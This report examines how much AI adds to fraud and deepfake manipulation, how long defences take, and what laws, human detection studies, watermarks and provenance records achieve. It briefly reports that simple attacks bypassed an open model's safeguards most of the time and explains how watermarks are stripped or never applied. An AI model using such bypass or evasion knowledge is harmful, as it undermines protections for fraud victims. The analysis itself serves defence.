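A single theft of $25 million attracts attention, but it can't show how much AI adds to fraud as a whole. The FBI's figures for reported losses from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Generative AI spread over the same years, so it is tempting to blame AI for the rise. However, the FBI linked only $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI. Even if criminals could have stolen none of that money without it, AI would account for only

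0.893 / (21 − 10.3) ≈ 8%

of the increase.

Losses to investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, grew more, doubling from $3.3 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in 2024. That increase was about half of the total rise over those two years. Losses to business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, barely changed, from $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Cloned voices and fake video calls should help with this kind of fraud more than any other, so its nearly flat total is fairly good evidence that cases like Arup's were still rare in 2024.

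The 8% figure could be much too low. Many victims never learn whether a voice was synthetic or whether software wrote the messages that won their trust, and criminals' use of chatbots may explain some of the growth in investment fraud. Victims can also wrongly blame AI. The complaints linked to AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI helps criminals commit larger frauds, or because people who lose more look harder for an explanation. Investigators could gather better evidence by examining a random sample of cases and recording which tools the criminals used.

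### Releasing a model in stages

Developers have tried several ways to allow more time to prepare for misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for deception and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

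On 22 August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model of the same size in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). It took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release had therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by just over six months. The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had said less about GPT-2, since its announcement showed that the result was possible and roughly how to get it.

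OpenAI used the time to study how people responded to the model's writing and to build a detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. It cautioned that the detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Supporters can argue from this that caution did little harm and gave researchers practice. Critics objected at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept a useful model from other scientists.

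The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. But the more serious weakness for lead time is that the main defence developed in those months was a detector for GPT-2's writing, which lost most of its value when better models replaced GPT-2. Banks and schools changed little in 2019 to prepare for machine-written text.

### Access for defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). It restricted the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

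The head start lasted about five months, by Anthropic's account. Fasano and colleagues wrote in late September that comparable models had "now arrived", citing GLM-5.3. Their simple attacks bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in presenting the model as dangerous. Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index, so the open model had nearly caught up. Z.ai took a much shorter precaution, holding back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

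By June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* had already argued that open models made the question of who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, because defenders were finding flaws in bulk with a model that no open model could match. But it was right that the restriction would soon lose its effect.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support limited access but list its drawbacks. It delays useful products, makes a company's claims about its model harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They worry most that defenders will waste the time it gives them. They compare this risk to China's experience with Covid-19, where strict controls held the virus back for two years, but too few elderly people had taken effective vaccines when the controls ended.

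To avoid a similar outcome, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a hospital or water company can use, and send engineers to install them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

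It is too early to judge the results. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to repair the internet than before.

Defender-first access would be harder to arrange for manipulation, because a software update can't protect the people a fraudster calls. It could still help institutions. In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, which cloned a voice from a 15-second sample, and gave it only to a small group of partners. It also urged banks to stop using voice recognition to give customers access to their accounts. This was good advice, and a buffer is meant to allow time for such warnings, but ElevenLabs had opened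 its tool to the public 14 months earlier, and the first known fraud using a cloned voice had happened five years earlier. OpenAI therefore lacked the clear lead that makes the case for limited access strongest.

### Delaying the next model

A developer can also delay building a more capable system. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued.

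*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the 42 days Anthropic gave up. An effect this small is plausible, because competitors did not stop and Anthropic's own researchers could keep developing methods to use in January. The exact figure deserves less trust, because it comes from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, and the same group's best-known scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

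Waiting six weeks would also allow time for security work that could make the finished model harder to steal, which would protect the buffer after the model exists. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make leading companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. A rule that binds every leading company would prevent most of the loss to competitors, and a company that has already accepted a delay is in a better position to ask for such a rule. The objection to a single developer waiting six weeks is that it would lose money, and the delay may change nothing if its rivals don't follow.

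Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This matters more for manipulation than the delay in training, because it keeps fraudsters from using a new ability after the company has discovered it. Neither measure affects abilities that have already spread. A bank worried about cloned voices gains no time from a delay in training, because its customers have been exposed to those tools since January 2023.

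## How well people can detect and resist AI manipulation

Until banks and phone companies have a defence in place, someone who gets a call in a cloned voice has to deal with it alone. They can listen for signs that the voice is artificial, or check the caller's story in a way that doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. Many experiments have measured how well people spot fakes, usually by asking volunteers to tell real media from synthetic media.

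### An early test with faces

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed 280 people 20 portraits each. The portraits came from a pool of 50 photographs and 50 images made by StyleGAN2, a face generator released in December 2019. Participants got 62% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For one image in five, most people gave the wrong answer. Participants' confidence was high and had no relation to their accuracy.

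Some participants had help. One group saw 20 examples of fakes beforehand. Another studied a list of ten typical flaws, such as mismatched earrings and impossible backgrounds. A third group studied the list and also had it under every picture.

| Help | Fakes recognised | Photographs recognised | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 68% | 60% |
| Examples of fakes | 62% | 60% | 61% |
| List of flaws | 62% | 66% | 64% |
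| List of flaws, with reminders | 69% | 60% | 64% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The reminders mostly made people more suspicious of everything, which is a bad tradeoff when fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 portraits someone sees online are fake. At these rates, the reminders would lead them to catch 69 fakes instead of 52, but also to reject about 3,910 real photographs instead of 3,130, or roughly 45 more for each extra fake caught. People who know that fakes are rare would probably call fewer portraits fake, so they should reject fewer real ones than in this example.

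### Current images, voices and videos

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a margin of error from 49% to 62%, so it could not be distinguished from guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. For still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56.1% accuracy across 36 studies, slightly but reliably better than guessing.

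Averages like these hide big differences between experiments. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people judged deliberately difficult images, with fakes from Midjourney, and got 54% right. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people got 85% right on portraits, with fakes from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Two-thirds of those portraits were fake, so someone who answered "AI" every time could expect to score about 67%, but the participants still clearly did better than Pavão's. Those who felt confident about spotting AI also scored higher, unlike in the StyleGAN2 experiment.

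In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people. A group of 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones as fake and 67% of the real voices as real. Another 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time.

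Comparing two clips is closer to a family emergency scam, in which the victim wonders whether the caller is really their daughter. But the listeners didn't know the speakers, and the average clip lasted only five seconds. Familiarity with the speaker may help. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* found that people identified 83% of fake videos of American presidents as fake when an actor provided the voice, and 72% when the speech was synthetic.

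In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) recorded four scam-call scripts designed to cause alarm or excitement. They used human and AI voices and added the same "um"s and pauses to both. Listeners correctly identified a voice as human or AI only 37.5% of the time, often with moderate to high confidence. The study had only 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those particular voices more than scam calls in general. Still, it suggests that hesitations, which people take as a sign of a human speaker, are no longer a useful clue.

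In *Sure Enough to Share?*, the largest of the recent video tests, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes. The fakes came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants got 62.5% right and on average said they were 64% sure of their answers. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 people, who got 60% right overall. They recognised only 43% of the fakes that Veo 3 had made from a written description, but 79% of those made by software that animated a still picture.

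Careful viewing seems to help, though few people watch videos on their phones this carefully. In Shi, Jiang and colleagues' (2026) *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, 40 participants watched each five-second clip twice in a laboratory and got 78% right, even though the fakes came from the newer Veo 3.1. On the second viewing, their eyes moved towards physical mistakes, such as a juice dispenser that stayed full while it poured.

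### How soon detection advice goes out of date

How accurately people detect fakes depends on the generators as well as the people, so accuracy can change even if the people don't. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Players recognised 71% of the fakes, close to the 73% in 2021. But they recognised 75% of fakes from older types of system and only 65% of those from commercial services and the newest language-model systems, which fraudsters are most likely to use.

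The pattern is similar for images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment by Högemann and colleagues in which people recognised substantially fewer images as AI-generated when they came from more advanced generators. Kim and Kim warn that clues that help people spot images from older generators may not work on newer ones. In their own test, the people who did better noticed texture or a painting-like look, rather than the odd earrings and backgrounds of the StyleGAN2 era.

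Release dates give a rough idea of how long a list of flaws stays useful. Stable Diffusion, which makes images by a different method, became public 32 months after StyleGAN2. The paper that tested the list of StyleGAN2's flaws appeared four months after that, in December 2022. Video generators change faster. Google released Veo 3.1 about five months after Veo 3, though a new version does not remove every flaw. A reasonable estimate is one to three years for images and voices, and perhaps less for video.

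Much of that time passes before anyone receives the advice. Xue and colleagues tested people in November 2025 and published a year later. If a flaw lasts 32 months, researchers take 12 months to test and publish advice about it, and schools and banks take another 12 to teach it, people can use the advice for

32 − 12 − 12 = 8 months

If a flaw in AI fakes lasts two years or less, advice to look for it is out of date before most people hear it. The advice still helps people spot fakes from criminals who use old tools, but it could also lead them to trust a fake that lacks the flaw.

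### Training, warnings and labels

Training helps people spot fakes, but only slightly. In Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis, average accuracy was 65% in experiments that gave people feedback, help from AI or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. Stockner and colleagues found 62% accuracy for still faces in experiments that tried to improve detection.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback on 110 people. Participants judged 40 videos, learned the right answer after each one, and then judged the same 40 again. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 68%, and from 60% to 68% with a second set of videos. They caught more fakes without rejecting more real videos, a better result than the StyleGAN2 reminders produced. But they still got about a third wrong, even though they had already seen every answer. Without a control group, we also can't tell how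 much of the gain was skill and how much was memory.

Some training research also uses old fakes. Hashmi and colleagues used videos from collections about five years old, and *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes a successful 2025 training trial that used StyleGAN faces. None of these results shows how long the improvement lasts or whether it extends to fakes from current generators.

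Warnings about tactics should stay useful longer than lists of flaws, because tactics such as false urgency and scapegoating don't change with the software. "Prebunking" teaches people to recognise such tactics before they meet them. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short prebunking videos as YouTube adverts, and viewers tested within a day were about 5% better at recognising the tactics. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of texts and videos could last a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, mentions the common criticism that prebunking games may make players more sceptical of everything instead of better at telling true from false.

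Labels on AI content, which many laws now require, also reduce trust in accurate material. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 5,000 people news headlines, some labelled "AI-generated". People believed the labelled headlines less and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect of labelling a headline false was about three times as large.

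Labeling messages as AI-written does not seem to make them much less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who was told that an AI wrote the message believed the label, but the message persuaded them about as much as it persuaded the others. Telling people that they are talking to an AI could even backfire, since Tomaino's participants argued back less when they believed their partner was a machine. Disclosure is probably more useful against impersonation, where the victim is wrong about who is speaking, but criminals have no reason to disclose that they are using AI.

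### Doubting what is real

People also mistake real media for fake. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players correctly accepted 73% of real recordings in 2021 but only 64% in the new version. Müller and Choong interpret the drop as growing distrust of genuine speech. That is plausible, but the real recordings came from different collections in the two years, so differences between the clips may explain some of the drop. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, viewers accepted real nature footage as real only 48% of the time.

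This kind of doubt has also appeared outside experiments, in Sudan. The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, went to war there in April 2023. Army supporters soon falsely claimed that the paramilitaries' leader, Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him alive were AI-made. According to Mohamed, the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed 378 people who had seen a later video of him, and 47% disbelieved it or were unsure. AI fakes were still rare in Sudan, so people did not need to have seen many to doubt real footage.

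False claims that a recording is AI-made don't always succeed. In July 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an embarrassing leaked recording of himself as AI-made, although it was authentic. Mohamed read 105 of the most-liked replies on X and found that 91% rejected Ardol's excuse. Eight months later, a news presenter posted an AI-made recording in which the army's commander seemed to order attacks on civilians. Of 106 replies, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed belief in it.

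The reasons people gave in their replies make their distrust of the fake recording less reassuring. Only 10% of these reasons were about AI, while 37% were about the presenter who had posted the recording. Some people accepted the recording as real and only disputed the story around it. Mohamed concludes that political loyalty influenced these judgements more than skill at detecting AI did. This influence may be weaker among people who didn't feel strongly enough to reply. In Ardol's case, the most common argument was that AI could not yet imitate inside jokes and overlapping voices. This was a good argument in 2023, but it gets weaker with each new generator.

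The Sudanese evidence is a reason to be careful with public warnings. A campaign that only tells people how convincing fakes have become could make it easier for them to dismiss real footage they dislike. Campaigns should also give people a way to check whether footage is real.

### Habits that work against a perfect fake

People can check a suspicious call without judging the voice, either by hanging up and calling the relative's usual number or by asking for a password the family has agreed on for emergencies. In March 2023, two months after ElevenLabs opened its voice tool to the public, the US Federal Trade Commission recommended calling back. The FBI recommended a secret word in December 2024.

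| Habit | Evidence | Time to spread | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking or listening for flaws | Many experiments, mostly with 55% to 65% accuracy | About two years, including research and teaching | When a better generator appears |
| Calling back on a known number | Follows from how the fraud works. A check with head office exposed the Arup fraud, but only after the money had gone | Minutes for one person. A company has to change its payment rules and enforce them | When nobody answers, or the victim has never met the caller |
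| Family password | Follows from how the fraud works | One conversation per family, but probably years for a whole country | When people panic, forget it or accept an excuse |

However good the fake is, calling back or asking for a password can expose it if frightened people remember to do so. Researchers could test this by making harmless imitation scam calls to volunteers months after they agreed on a password and counting how many ask for it.

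Neither habit protects people from every kind of manipulation. Someone in an online romance with a chatbot has no number they already knew to call, and checking identity doesn't help a voter who is reading a misleading argument. But when someone impersonates a relative or a finance director, the habits are useful, and teaching them is a much better use of a teacher's time than teaching a list of flaws, because the habits don't need updating.

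### Awareness, confidence and skill

Advice about AI scams only helps the people it reaches. In a 2024 survey of about 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank, 46% did not know that voice-cloning scams existed, about 20 months after easy cloning tools became public. The bank was promoting family passwords at the time, so an alarming result would have helped its campaign. The survey also found that 28% thought such a scam had targeted them in the past year, though people often can't tell whether a voice was cloned. The public also expects slower AI progress than experts do, which may make preparation seem less urgent.

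People's confidence depends on how researchers ask about it. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, 70% of 7,000 people in seven countries were not confident that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one. Barrington and colleagues' results support their doubt. But Hashmi and colleagues' participants, who rated themselves after taking the test, overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

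Xue and colleagues' participants predicted their average score almost exactly, but they also placed themselves about 13 percentile points too high compared with other people. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right after expecting 59%, while the top quarter got 82% right after expecting 64%. Some of this gap is luck, because each person judged only 18 videos. If everyone had the same skill, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about

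√(0.625 × 0.375 / 18) ≈ 0.114

or 11.4 percentage points, and the actual figure was 13.7. Many people in the bottom quarter were therefore probably unlucky rather than unusually bad at the task, and would do better in a second test.

Overconfidence may help fakes spread. Participants who overestimated their accuracy were more willing to share videos they believed were real. People who used AI more, or considered themselves knowledgeable about it, scored higher but overestimated their performance by more. Older people scored lower but did not expect to do correspondingly worse.

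A bank learns little about how well protected its customers are from a survey on whether people think they could spot a fake. It would learn more by asking whether they have agreed on a password with their family, and whether they called back the last time someone phoned to ask for money.

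## How long laws, labels and platform rules take

A family can agree on a password in one conversation, but removing fake nudes from websites and telling voters that a video is synthetic depend on legislatures, platforms and standards bodies. These institutions publish the dates of their actions, so the defence time for such protections can be measured fairly well.

The table shows four responses, with the number of months since the warning in brackets. For sexual deepfakes, the count starts with Samantha Cole's report of December 2017. For the others, it starts in February 2018, when Brundage and colleagues warned about fake speech and video.

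| Response | Proposal | Adoption | Duties begin | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes | June 2024 (78) | May 2025 (89) | May 2026 for platforms (101) | April 2026, a criminal conviction (100) |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, on marking and labelling | April 2021 (38) | June 2024 (76) | August 2026 (102) | Too recent |
| Texas law on political deepfakes | Early 2019 (about 12) | June 2019 (16) | September 2019 (19) | None widely reported |
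| Signed provenance records | November 2019 (21) | January 2022, first standard (47) | August 2026, as one way to comply with Article 50 (102) | Too recent |

Three of the four took more than eight years, much longer than the 30 months the hypothetical bank needs to change its payment checks.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, a year after Cole's report, but it did not pass. Some states acted sooner than Congress, and Virginia's ban on sharing faked nude images took effect in July 2019. The Take It Down Act reached the Senate only in June 2024, after fake nudes of schoolgirls and of the singer Taylor Swift had made national news. It became law on 19 May 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*).

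The Act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Platforms had a further year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

Sexual deepfakes had spread widely by September 2019, 21 months after the warning. The Act took 23 months from its introduction to the start of the platforms' duties. If Congress had started the same process in December 2017, the protection gap would have been

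23 − 21 = 2 months

whereas the actual gap was

101 − 21 = 80 months

Almost all of the gap came from starting late. The calculation slightly overstates how quickly Congress could have acted in 2017, because a bill then would have had less support, and public anger in 2023 and 2024 may be what made 23 months possible. Platforms also had a year's grace, so the removal duty was still four months away when Grok produced its millions of sexualised images in January 2026.

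The Justice Department believes James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed women with AI-made sexual images, was the first person convicted under the Act. The Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar's *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reported the conviction on 8 April, almost eleven months after the signing. Strahler had made more than 700 images, and experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such cases were getting harder to prosecute. In June, federal authorities seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). More prosecutions followed, though Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported serious questions about some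 of them.

The duties on platforms have produced fewer results so far. The FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before the deadline, and Newsroom America lists warning letters to a dozen websites the day after it. In September the agency was inviting victims to report platforms that ignored them (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The share of requests that platforms meet within 48 hours would be much better evidence that the law works than letters and complaint forms are. The rule about identical copies is also weak, because a harasser can generate a new picture in seconds, and the victim then has to find it and file another request.

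The EU reacted to Grok much faster. Its ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). It helped that the Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)), so legislators could add the ban to a bill already under consideration.

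A ban also needs someone to enforce it. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that Belgium had chosen a regulator, but its parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. The protection gap in those countries therefore lasts beyond the ban's official start date.

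### The EU's marking and labelling rules

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered chatbots and deepfakes but did not require machine-readable marks. The procedure was slow enough that negotiators were able to add this requirement after ChatGPT appeared.

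Most of the duties began on 2 August 2026, as planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Nearly every popular generator was on the market by August, so the marking duty did not take full effect until 106 months after the warning. Since 2 December, a provider that fails to mark its output has risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

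The four-month postponement is short by the standards of the AI Act. The same regulation delayed the main rules for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Estimates of defence time based on the dates in a new law should allow for such delays.

The practical instructions for Article 50 also came late. The Commission published its voluntary code on 10 June (European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)), 53 days before the duties began. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026). But xAI, which makes Grok, and the image generator Midjourney were not on the list in September. The law still applies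 to them, but they have to find their own way to prove that they comply.

### Political deepfakes in American law

Texas had a working law 19 months after the warning, and large-scale exposure did not come until 2026. By dates alone, this is the best result in the table.

The law made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake within 30 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It defined a deepfake as a video, so it would not have covered a robocall like the one that imitated Joe Biden's voice in 2024. The 30-day limit also leaves out most of a campaign. Legislators wrote the law for the anonymous forger most people expected in 2019, and prosecutors have to prove an intent to deceive, which is difficult if a political group openly pays for an advert.

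A law can also pass in time and still provide no protection, because a court may block it. In September 2024 California's governor signed a law that let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes for a longer period around the vote. Christopher Kohls, who had made the parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk shared, challenged it immediately. A federal judge blocked most of the law 15 days after the signing, and struck it down in August 2025 because it restricted free speech. Rules that only require a disclaimer are usually easier to defend in court than bans, which may be why so many states chose them. However, most AI adverts in the 2026 midterms ran without a disclaimer.

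Federal agencies relied more on existing laws. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden robocall, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on artificial voices in automated calls also covered AI-cloned voices. In September it fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the robocall, $6 million for disguising the number the call came from. That month the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new rule on AI, reasoning that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applied whatever the technology. Existing laws also had limits, as when a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

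### How signed records and hidden marks work

Labels depend on someone knowing that a file came from AI. Two main kinds of provenance data are meant to supply that knowledge.

A signed record travels with the file and works like a tamper-evident seal:

1. The camera or generator computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and a statement of what made the file and when.
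3. It signs the record with a secret key that belongs to the manufacturer or software company.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and uses a public key to check the signature.

If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since the device signed it. Editing software that supports the system can add its own signed entry, so the record becomes a history of the file. But a valid signature does not show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake shown on a screen. The device can also be at fault. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for its new signing service after a photographer found a way to make a camera sign an image it had not taken.

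A watermark is a hidden mark in the content itself. In an image, software changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. In text, the mark has to be in the choice of words.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described one way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each word, the program uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the model slightly favour green. Someone who knows the rule can count the green words. In ordinary writing about half the words are green, and the distance from that average, in standard deviations, for a text of *T* words with *G* green ones is

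*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

If the model chooses green words 65% of the time, a 200-word text has about 130 of them, which gives a *z* of about 4.2. About one human-written text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. At 50 words, *z* is only about 2.1, and about one human-written text in 60 would score that high. To be as certain about a short message, the developer would have to make the model favour green words more strongly, which would make the writing worse.

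This is roughly the compromise behind the EU code. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired its drafting, says that marking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Most fraudulent text messages are shorter than that, and so were the AI replies that matched those of coached debaters, at 50 words. Anthropic says its own text watermark can't be traced to a person or a conversation. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the watermark would help an investigator recognise machine-written propaganda without identifying who ordered it.

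Ordinary sharing affects the two kinds differently.

| What happens to an image | Signed record | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| A platform compresses the upload | Often lost | Usually survives |
| Someone crops or retouches it | No longer matches, unless the editing software adds an entry | Often survives |
| Someone redraws it with another AI model | Lost | Often lost |
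| Someone made it with an open-weight model and marking turned off | Never there | Never there |

Because the marks have different weaknesses, the EU code calls for signatories to combine several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Nothing in the code helps with the last row. A determined fraudster can avoid both kinds of mark, so the marks are better for informing honest users than for catching criminals. They may be most reliable when a news agency or an election office uses them to sign its genuine material, rather than in their usual role of labelling AI-generated content.

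### Adoption, and what audits found

Adobe announced its plan for signed records in November 2019, and an industry coalition published the first full standard in January 2022. The first camera to support it, an expensive Leica, went on sale 21 months later. OpenAI began attaching records to its images in February 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025. Hidden marks pose a further problem because a detector normally recognises only its own company's pattern. Google has been reducing this problem by sharing its SynthID watermark with partners that include Apple, ElevenLabs, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

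The platforms where people see the files are further behind. Three audits from 2025 tested different parts of the chain:

- Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 38% marked their output adequately in machine-readable form, and 18% put a visible label on deepfakes.
- The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled about 30% of them.
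- The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its signed record intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and then only in the description.

The Post's test used one video, so it is weak evidence about how often platforms fail, but it is the most informative of the three audits about the cause. The generator had attached provenance data, which was lost or went unused after the upload. This suggests that a legal duty would do the most good if it applied to platforms. A California law of October 2025 is due to require large platforms to detect and show provenance data from January 2027. All three audits predate Article 50's duties, so someone should repeat them in 2027 before concluding that labelling doesn't work.

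Meta signed the EU code but warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people" (PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026)). The concern is reasonable, since labels can lower trust in accurate material, though Meta also has an interest in fewer obligations.

### Banks, newsrooms and election offices

Organisations that face manipulation directly can prepare without waiting for a law. Vendors publish many alarming surveys about how few have done so, usually to sell a product. Official and non-profit figures are less common and tend to measure something slightly different.

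In November 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of AI in British finance. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud, but 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. Neither figure measures whether a bank would stop a payment after a call from a cloned voice. Also in November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit warned banks about deepfake fraud, 22 months after easy voice cloning reached the public.

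Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, usually up to £85,000. This defence does not depend on predicting the criminals' tactic, and it gives banks a financial reason to improve their checks. But the rule took effect 97 months after the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint in September 2016. A voluntary code was a useful stopgap, covering many customers 32 months after the complaint.

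Journalists have adopted AI faster than their employers have written rules for it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's 2025 survey of more than 200 journalists in developing and emerging countries found that over 80% used AI tools, while 13% said their employer had an official policy on them. The sample was not random, and a policy on writing with AI is different from a procedure for checking a leaked recording. American election offices lost some of their support in early 2025, when the federal cybersecurity agency stopped funding the centre through which they shared warnings about threats. In all these places, a better measure of readiness would be a drill that times how long someone takes to check a harmless fake through another channel.

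### Whether institutions always lag

In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign-policy experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI by 2035, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. The AI100 panel, a group of experts convened through Stanford University, reports every five years. In 2026 it found governance fragmented, with little agreement between states, and said that few people had predicted AI's progress, according to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel did not directly claim in its main findings that institutions lag behind capabilities, but the findings are consistent with that claim.

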